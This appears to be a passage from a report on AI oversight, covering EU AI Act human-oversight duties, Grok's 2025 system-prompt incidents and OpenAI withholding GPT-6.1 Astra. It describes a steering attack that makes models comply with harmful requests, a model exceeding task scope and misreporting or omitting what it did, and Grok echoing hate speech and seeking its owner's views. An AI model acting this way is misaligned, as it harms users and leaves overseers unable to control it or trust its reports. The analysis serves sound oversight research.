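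In the second experiment, which reveals more about oversight, Nguyen and colleagues used the same formula to make models comply with harmful requests. Harmless prompts were the desired set and harmful ones the set to correct. The attack succeeded 94.85% of the time on Llama3.1-8B and 92.65% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B. The experiment measured how often the safeguards failed, although the paper's conclusion lists it under "jailbreak prevention". The controller reduced the error in both experiments, but here the error was the model's tendency to refuse.

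Both experiments count as control in TS 8200's engineering sense, which does not depend on who chose the target. Anyone overseeing the feedback loop would need to know which examples the engineers used and when they changed them, and be able to have the vector removed, but the equation provides for none of this.

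## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, so people must be able to see what such a system is doing and step in. High-risk systems include those intended for fields such as hiring, education, border control and access to essential services, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Article 14 sets out the oversight that must be made possible by the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market. Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

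In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses an AI system that recommends approving or refusing applications for housing support. A software company is the provider, the agency is the deployer, and the overseers are clerks who can change a recommendation before the decision letter goes out.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, where technically feasible, or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

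The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. The first column of the table paraphrases the law, and the other two apply it to the benefits agency:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What engineers could supply | What they could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A record of known weaknesses and a dashboard | Time to watch the dashboard |
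| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Warnings and practice cases with errors in them | A clerk's willingness to disagree |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations and confidence scores | Knowledge of housing law |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A working override | Permission to use it without being penalised |
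| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A working stop button | Authority to halt the agency's work |

Disregarding, overriding and reversing an AI system's output are different tasks. A clerk disregards a recommendation by deciding the case herself, and overrides it by replacing "refuse" with "approve". If the refusal letter has already gone out, she has to reverse the decision, which may mean sending a new letter and making back payments. Reversal depends on the agency's payment system and rules as much as on the AI.

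ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is most obviously right for the last two rows of the table. But overriding a single decision doesn't require a steering method, since a box on the clerk's screen would be enough. Steering helps when an error recurs. If the system treats irregular income as a reason to refuse, a new line in the system prompt might correct the next thousand recommendations. The clerk probably can't write that line herself, so she would need someone at the agency or the provider to act on what she tells them.

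An agency could also turn the override rate into an optimisation target. A manager who sees clerks override 8% of recommendations might ask the provider to tune the system until the rate falls to 2%. The lower rate would be an improvement if the system had become more accurate, but the rate would fall just as far if the system had learned to write more persuasive explanations for the same mistakes.

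Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because the second checker can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25, but if the second checker simply follows the first, the rate stays at one in five. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

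### Who does the overseeing

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A clerk with an override button lacks that authority if her manager won't let her press it. No steering method could give it to her, because it depends on the agency's rules and on how managers treat clerks who use it.

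Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. It does not set the number of cases per clerk or specify what a clerk must have authority to do. One agency might let any clerk halt the system, while another might let clerks change single decisions but require a director's approval to halt anything. Both could claim that their overseers have the "necessary" authority.

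Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object that laws such as the AI Act call for effective oversight without defining it as a capacity that people can develop. They want schools, professional training and lifelong learning to teach it. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on whether such teaching would work. Article 26 requires training, but a short course might be enough if the article is read leniently.

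The agency also has duties. It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and cooperate with the authorities. Unlike a clerk's override button, these duties give people outside the agency a role.

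The agency must keep any automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant challenges a refusal after eight months, the record of what the system recommended may be gone, unless the agency decided that benefit decisions call for a longer period.

### When the duty applies

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply six days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The benefits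 agency would fall under the earlier date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for the deployer's duties.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, made compliance costs heavier than lawmakers had expected. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

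The first of these standards, EN 18286, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act. A provider could therefore follow the standard closely and still have no agreed way to show that a clerk's override works.

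The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and on moving a system to a safe state. Other clauses cover reaction time, overload, tests for automation bias and cases where people cannot feasibly intervene in real time. DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it will probably do more to define a working override than to settle how much authority a clerk has.

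DIN took comments on the draft in Germany until 7 October 2026. Such drafts normally go to a formal vote, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the vote if the earlier consultation goes well. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, even a sound objection to its test for automation bias could come too late for the first edition.

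The people who write the standard will in practice decide how effective oversight is measured. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that industry involvement in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a guideline on Article 14 for the period before harmonised standards are ready.

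### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define "effective". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition based on the aim of reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
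- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests properly into account.

An overseer can have causal power without a stop button. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot may need one, while for a tool that assesses university applications it might be enough to disregard the output and report the problem to the provider. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", as is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The benefits clerk has no causal power if her overrides go into a queue that nobody reads.

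An overseer can have epistemic access without complete knowledge, and self-control without slow deliberation. Someone who hits a stop button by reflex to save a colleague still has self-control. But a person watching a fleet of self-driving cars may find the job so dull that her mind inevitably wanders, and then she lacks self-control in this sense even though she is sober and conscientious. An overseer also needs fitting intentions, because a racist overseer of university admissions could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires and use them to reject qualified applicants.

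According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A clerk with no real power to change a decision is therefore not morally responsible for it in this sense, and the agency can't fairly blame her when the system wrongly refuses someone.

Sterz and colleagues match most of Article 14 to their conditions. The abilities to override and stop the system require causal power and self-control, while understanding the system and interpreting its output are kinds of epistemic access. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, which cover both access and power. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act, which regulates what people do rather than why, although its penalties give companies a reason to behave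 well. One gap is that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but does not mention its input. A clerk who correctly interprets a refusal may still miss that someone typed the applicant's income with an extra zero.

Several features of a workplace affect more than one condition. Time pressure can deprive a clerk of knowledge and, if the override is available only briefly, of power. A duty to explain her decisions may make her more careful, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, agreeing becomes easier. Combined roles can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. The only way to correct an unfair shortlist may then be to interview people who look less suitable on paper.

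The definition is useful for finding out why oversight fails, but much less useful for judging whether oversight is good enough, because it depends heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. They expect that courts will have to decide, since following a harmonised standard creates only a presumption of compliance, and they warn that the standards themselves may not survive legal scrutiny. The definition also concerns a single overseer, and an agency may give even an excellent overseer far too many cases.

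A steering method can contribute to an overseer's causal power, and tools that explain a model's output can contribute to their epistemic access. Neither gives self-control to an overseer who is tired or motivation to one who is indifferent.

### Whether overseers catch errors

The evidence on human oversight that Sterz and colleagues review is mixed. People often rely too much on automated systems and miss wrong or unfair outputs. They also overrule accurate outputs because they distrust the system or have too much confidence in themselves. Critics point to a lack of evidence that people and AI systems can reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. It is also odd to ask people to supervise a system that an organisation bought because it expected the system to outperform them.

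*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which Sterz and colleagues cite, reports a more encouraging result. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls about child welfare. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. The staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They were experienced and had other information about each case, so the result may not carry over to a clerk who sees little except the recommendation.

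Task design can also help. In one line of research, the system offers a short list of answers, built to include the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, people who could choose only from such a list were more accurate. The method improves decisions by restricting the person's freedom, which is hard to reconcile with a legal right to override. An overseer who can choose only from the list cannot correct the system when the right answer is missing.

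Other experiments have made people think about a case for a while before deciding. This seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer somewhat, though people accept the system less. An agency could also hide the recommendation until the clerk has reached her own view. Her check would be more independent, but the agency would lose most of the time the system was supposed to save. Training people on a system's past failures can help them spot similar ones, but the benefits of training and of displaying confidence scores have been inconsistent.

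All of this research predates the middle of 2024, so it says little about how well people catch the mistakes of current AI agents.

An agency could find out how well its own clerks do by planting known errors among real cases. Suppose it gives two clerks the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The first clerk approves everything and ends up with 950 correct decisions. The second catches 30 of the errors but also overturns 40 recommendations that were right:

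$$950 - 40 + 30 = 940$$

The second clerk catches more errors, but her decisions are slightly less accurate overall. Whether she is the better overseer depends on how serious the errors are. If the 30 errors she caught would have left families homeless and the 40 she introduced only delayed a payment by a day, she has done more good than harm. A test for automation bias would overrate her if it counted only the errors she caught, and would favour the clerk who did nothing if it measured only accuracy.

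*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards bodies are developing documents to guide this testing, including the European framework and the draft ISO/IEC 42105. For the benefits agency, a useful test would have to report missed errors and wrong overrides separately, and cover clerks working at their normal speed.

### How many people it takes

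Even a very good clerk can review only so many cases. If the agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes two minutes, the work comes to

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 2}{60} \approx 333 \text{ hours a day}, \qquad \frac{333}{8} \approx 41.7$$

The agency would need about 42 full-time reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. If they spent six hours a day on reviews and the rest on training, meetings and harder cases, it would need 56.

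Now suppose that software flags 2% of decisions as doubtful and the clerks review only those. Reviewing the 200 flagged cases takes six hours and 40 minutes, so one person can do it. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection as one thing that can improve an overseer's knowledge, because it lets her concentrate on fewer cases. But she can then correct errors only in the cases the software flags.

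Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong, and 60 of those are among the flagged cases. If the clerk catches 80% of the 60, she corrects 48, and 52 wrong decisions go out. Even a perfect clerk would correct only 60. An inspector who watched her work would see careful reviews and a functioning override, but not the 40 errors in cases that were never flagged.

The agency could estimate the number of missed errors by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases. Among 9,800 unflagged decisions with 40 errors, a daily sample of 300 would contain about 1.2 errors on average. It would contain none on roughly 29% of days, so one day without errors would be weak evidence that few were missed, but five days of samples would contain about six on average. This would take another ten hours of work a day, far less than reviewing everything.

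An agency can easily set the flagging threshold to reduce work rather than to catch errors. Flagging 1% of cases instead of 2% halves the clerk's work, and if the agency looks only at how many cases she overturns, the system may even seem to have improved. Somebody has to decide how many missed errors are tolerable, and others besides the person paying the clerks have a stake in that decision.

### Fast agents and irreversible actions

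Unlike the benefits system, AI agents often act without waiting for a person, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act's oversight provisions suit them badly. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are not necessarily high-risk, and Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft Commission guidelines under which adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, and agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose count together as one system. The benefits agency therefore couldn't avoid Article 14 by having one agent collect documents, another score them and a third draft the letter.

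The most obvious difficulty is that an agent can act faster than a person can stop it. If an agent takes five actions a second and an overseer needs ten seconds to notice a fault and press stop, the agent will have taken another 50 actions by then. Even if the stop button works as Article 14 requires, 50 applicants may already have received refusal letters. An agency can slow the agent down where it matters, for instance by holding every refusal for an hour before sending it.

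Some actions cannot be reversed, such as emailing an applicant's medical history to a stranger. Stopping the agent may also be unsafe if it has closed someone's old benefit claim but not yet opened the new one. A person has to approve actions like these beforehand, which again takes two minutes per decision. If the agent asked for approval of everything, the agency would need 42 reviewers again, so the provider and the agency have to choose which actions need approval.

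An overseer may also struggle to know when to step in. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small office vending machine for a month. The model sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. Someone approving each sale might have let most of them through, because the problem was the pattern across sales. The paper also argues that regulators who check on agents only occasionally are poorly equipped to oversee them and intervene.

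### "Controllable" in Chinese policy

Chinese official documents use "controllable" both for how AI systems behave and for the country's command of the technology. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a government-appointed expert committee issued in 2021, say people should be able to leave an interaction with an AI system or suspend the system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. This provision is fairly close to the stop button in Article 14.

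In April 2025, however, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, that China should build an "independent and controllable" base of AI hardware and software. "Controllable" here means that China can develop and supply the technology without depending on other countries. At the same session he called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, where the word again refers to the systems themselves. A benefits system that ran entirely on Chinese chips and software could be controllable in the industrial sense even if no clerk could override it.

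## Grok and the power to rewrite a model's instructions

An owner can firmly control an AI system while the people affected by its output cannot correct it. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to this in 2025. It replies publicly on the social network X, which xAI owns, when a user tags it in a post. xAI writes the system prompt for these replies, and several times that year a change to Grok's instructions altered what it wrote about politics, sometimes overnight.

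In February, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt instructing it to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reports. Users could read the prompt at the time, and xAI reversed the change after some of them pointed it out.

### The May 2025 change

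At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and business software. Experts and a South African court have rejected the claim, as CNN's Gold notes in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about South Africa. She told the Associated Press, whose report Newsday (2025) carried, that the replies made nearly identical points, whereas a chatbot's answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly caused it to appear far too often.

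The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late the next day, xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its review of prompt changes, but not who had made it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

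The change was "unauthorized" because xAI had not approved it. If a senior manager had approved the same line in Grok's instructions, the change would have been authorised, but Grok would still have brought up South Africa when people asked about baseball.

### The July 2025 changes

In June, Musk said that Grok would get a rewrite and asked X users for "divisive facts", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The suggestions included Holocaust denial. On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and named Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into worse, as NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Press reports and xAI's own statement give this sequence, in Pacific time:

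| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 5 July | Grok writes that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios |
| 6 July | xAI adds instructions to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7 July, 11 pm | A code update adds a set of discarded instructions to Grok's input |
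| 8 July, morning | xAI's staff notice the posts and begin to investigate |
| 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI disables Grok on X |
| 12 July | xAI apologises and turns the account back on |

xAI blamed the code update. Its engineers ran ablations, tests that take parts of an input away to see which parts matter, and identified three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another had it reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third had it reply like a human and keep things engaging. The result, xAI said, was that Grok went along with whatever came earlier in a thread, including hate speech.

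This probably explains the worst of Grok's behaviour on 8 July, but not everything. Its remark about Hollywood came before both the code update and the new instructions of 6 July. NPR, writing before xAI's explanation, linked the behaviour to the instruction about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on 8 July. That morning, Fortune had reported complaints that Grok had shifted to the right under the new instructions. Outsiders can't easily determine how much each change contributed, because only xAI could repeat the tests on the system as it ran that day. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* said it was hard to be sure of the cause without knowing what was in the training data.

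xAI was also slower than it had to be. Its staff noticed the posts in the morning, so Grok stayed on for at least three hours after they knew. According to a video transcript, 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, nobody at the company could explain the behaviour during the 16 hours that the update was live. But engineers do not need to explain a fault before they switch a system off. And unless the bad posts only began in the morning, the round-the-clock monitoring that xAI had promised in May missed them overnight.

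xAI then deleted the discarded instructions and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had set it off. It also said that it had added monitoring and pre-release checks.

### Later changes and official responses

A few days later, xAI reported another problem, this time with its new model, Grok 4. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions but that xAI had made it, and searched for what Musk or xAI had said to align itself with the company. Willison (2025) records that xAI added an instruction requiring answers to come from independent analysis, and published the change on GitHub. By xAI's account, the model had inferred on its own whose opinions to follow, so checking its instructions for one to agree with Musk would not have revealed the problem.

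Musk also intervened over individual answers. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

To measure the overall effect, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). These counts are weaker evidence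 of an overall push than they may seem. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, for instance, a fair coin tossed 36 times would give at least 22 heads about 12% of the time. The fact that the changes often followed Musk's own complaints is stronger evidence.

In July 2025, Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to NPR. By March 2026, X was investigating new racist and hateful posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an incident report with an AI-generated summary. The report adds that regulators worldwide were increasing their scrutiny and imposing restrictions. It describes the posts as responses to users' prompts, so a change in Grok's instructions may not have caused them.

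### Power without precision

The case matters because a model can respond readily to its owner's instructions while outsiders have no say in them. The evidence that outsiders had no say is stronger than the evidence that Grok did what its owner wanted.

Nobody outside xAI could approve, amend or undo an instruction for Grok's replies on X. The company chose this restriction, which the technology did not require. The Times's reporters could run Grok under different system prompts through xAI's programming interface, but this did not change the replies on X.

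Grok responded to its instructions, though often not in the way xAI says it intended. In May, the new response appeared in conversations where it made no sense. In July, xAI wrote that the three lines had "undesirably steered" Grok. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. By xAI's account, Grok was not very steerable on 8 July, though outsiders cannot check what xAI intended. Musk's overnight fix suggests that changing one answer is much easier than changing a model's overall politics without side effects.

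The power can still do harm despite this imprecision. Someone who can change overnight what a chatbot tells the public has power over that public even if half the changes go wrong, and those changes may do the most damage.

Some outsiders did influence Grok, but harmfully. xAI had Grok match the tone of each thread, which let neo-Nazi users pull it towards their own views. Musk called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". Ordinary users with a reasonable complaint probably had less effect on it that day than the trolls did.

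### Sawaf's argument

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that a developer steering its own model is not governing it, however well it steers. On this view, governance requires one party to judge and another to be judged, just as a football match needs a referee who isn't on either team.

Sawaf also argues that if a model checks its own output, whatever corrupts the output may corrupt the check too. Even a flawless check would not be enough, because nobody else could verify that it was flawless, just as a brilliant auditor on a company's payroll can't produce an independent audit. Courts, bank supervisors and drug regulators are all separate from those they judge. Sawaf wants governance to hold against every kind of threat, from a harmful answer to an AI system that acts without permission, and gives no credit for partial coverage.

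The proposed remedy is a "judgment layer" between the model and its users, outside the developer's authority. It would apply rules that governments write to every prompt before it reaches the model and to every answer before it reaches the user.

xAI fits the diagnosis well. In July it wrote the instructions, investigated the failure, decided that it had fixed the problem and turned Grok back on. But Sawaf's argument combines two kinds of separation. The investigators were people at xAI and not Grok itself, so a fault in Grok's prompt did not corrupt their judgement. They did have the same employer as whoever caused the fault. The point about shared corruption therefore applies to models that check themselves, while the point about authority applies to xAI.

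### Access, internal control and degrees of separation

One reply is that only a developer knows its model well enough to judge it. The July investigation offers some support for this, since xAI could find the three lines by experiment while outsiders had to guess. Sawaf accepts that oversight needs deep access but denies that it has to come from inside the firm, because drug regulators and bank supervisors already have such access to the firms they judge. That seems right, and a law could require developers to give an outside judge the access it would need.

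Sawaf's own layer, however, would lack the access needed for a case like Grok. It could have blocked the praise of Hitler, but it might well miss a gradual shift across 41 political questions, because each answer could be acceptable by itself. Governments would also write the rules for what a chatbot may say about politics, which many people would find no more reassuring than letting Musk write them.

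Another reply is that internal control does something useful. xAI's staff were able to switch Grok off everywhere on X that afternoon, faster than any regulator could have. Sawaf agrees that safety engineering is valuable and should continue, and denies only that it is governance. Much of this disagreement is about what to call internal control. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, switching Grok off was control and the investigation afterwards was oversight, although one company did both. The choice of term matters when a company cites its internal controls as a reason for outsiders to stay away. xAI's record is poor support for that argument. An employee bypassed colleagues in February, someone bypassed the review process in May, and in July discarded instructions went live despite the new checks that xAI had promised.

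The most damaging reply is that separation can be a matter of degree. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates governance arrangements on a four-point scale from "failing" to "strong". It rates accountability as strong in the AI medical device regime run by the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, although that regime relies partly on manufacturers' reports. Sawaf holds up the FDA as a model of separation, yet faults the EU AI Act for regulating AI systems through what their providers report. The FDA still depends on companies, though less so because it also examines trial data and inspects factories.

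Sawaf accepts that self-evaluation can be reliable if the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's, and independence comes in degrees. A safety team that Musk could not dismiss would be more independent than one he could dismiss, and an auditor appointed by a parliament would be more independent still. Sawaf is right that xAI's own assurances could not settle whether it had handled the July incident properly, but that does not mean every arrangement short of full separation fails equally.

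### Who should have the last word?

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, compares two candidates for final authority: the provider, which knows the model best, and the deployer, which answers for what happens. Wang would let providers limit what a model can do but give deployers the last word on particular high-impact actions. (Wang works for a company, and the paper promotes Wang's own scheme for approving and recording such actions.)

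This division makes sense for a bank that uses somebody else's model. It helps little with Grok on X, where one company is both provider and deployer. Wang favours deployers mainly because those who bear the consequences should have the authority, and some of the consequences of Grok's posts fell on people outside the company. On 8 July, Grok identified a woman in a video as the owner of an X account, apparently wrongly, and made antisemitic insinuations about the surname on it. The person behind that account cannot sensibly have final authority over Grok's prompt, but could have a right to complain to an independent body with the power to act.

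### Making the power accountable

Publishing the instructions is the easiest remedy. It worked in February, when users found the offending line by reading them. It failed in July because the line about not being afraid to offend appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison suggests updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. But the July lines came from code that added text to the input, so the public copy would have to include everything the model receives. xAI still listed a public collection of Grok prompts in October 2025, though a reader can't tell from the collection whether it is complete.

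Requiring approval for changes has a different weakness, which is that it does little to protect the public from the owner. xAI promised in May that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, but the reviewers presumably work for xAI too. Such a rule protects the owner from the staff, so it might have stopped the February change, but it would hardly have stopped Musk's overnight fix.

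A change log would record the full text of every version of a model's instructions, when it went live, and who wrote and approved it. With such a log, xAI's engineers could have compared Grok's input before and after 11 pm on 7 July and perhaps found the discarded instructions within minutes. The Times's test shows what outsiders can do with old prompts, but it could cover only the prompts the reporters had.

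An outside reviewer with access to the log could run a similar test after every change and publish the results. Someone would have to choose the questions, much as someone has to choose the readout in the test by Cheng and colleagues. Reviewing changes before they go live would be stricter, but it could delay an urgent fix. One workable rule would let xAI immediately switch Grok off or restore a reviewed prompt, but require review before any new wording goes live.

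Even with all of this in place, xAI could publish a slanted prompt, log it, hear the reviewer's objections and keep it. Only a right to compel reversal would let someone else overrule that decision. The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act would probably not help, since it covers only high-risk systems. Turkey's partial block was a crude substitute because it restricted access to Grok but left the prompt unchanged. An order to restore the earlier prompt would be more precise, and xAI could easily comply if the log contains the old text.

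A body with the power to rewrite Grok's instructions would have the same power over the public as Musk has now. It would be safer if the body could only order xAI to restore an earlier, reviewed version, and if xAI could appeal to a court. Such an order would still change only the prompt, so it might do very little if xAI had trained Grok to give slanted answers without any instruction.

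## OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

xAI's internal reviews failed to stop bad instructions from reaching Grok. OpenAI's internal tests did stop a model in September 2026. The company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of a task and at telling users truthfully what it had done.

According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal story of 28 September, OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

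### What the tests found

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reprints the Journal's story, which draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems. She told the paper that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

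Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. The agent deletes a colleague's old drafts without asking, then reports that it only renamed some files. The deletion exceeded the agent's scope, and the false report means nobody knows the drafts need restoring. Roughly, the deletion fails TS 8200's condition about executing instructions, and the false report fails its condition about representing state.

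*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported on the day of the Journal's story that OpenAI had confirmed the decision. OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. Accounts of what the tests found come from Jain's interview and other press reports. The Journal's story gives no scores or threshold.

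### Who decided

The Journal attributes the decision to the company and names no individual. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If OpenAI followed this procedure, its leaders made the choice, and everyone with a role in it worked for OpenAI or sat on its board.

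However, it isn't clear that the framework applied. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says the 2025 version has established thresholds for biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Misleading users and exceeding a task's scope are not on that list. The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet was therefore probably separate from the framework, and outsiders can't look it up.

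A release condition, in the strict sense, is a test result that a system must reach before a developer may deploy it. OpenAI had one if it fixed the required result before testing. If its leaders instead looked at the scores and decided that they were too low, they exercised judgement, which may have been good but which nobody outside the company can check against a rule. Many developers have at least some written conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's safeguards are insufficient.

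A release condition also doesn't cover what happens before release. Many of the known 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation involved internal models that the company never meant to release. *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026) quotes Jain telling the Journal that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but sets an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. OpenAI's November post describes a safety review before a model can move from research to employee use, and another before public release.

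### The successor

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. According to the system card (the launch's safety report), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include a section called "Blocker Deception", presumably about this problem.

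OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misled users about its actions, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra about the difficulties it had met. Both decisions may have been right. Omitting an obstacle can be much less serious than lying about an action, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been far better than GPT-6.1 Astra overall. But without the scores and the threshold for each decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

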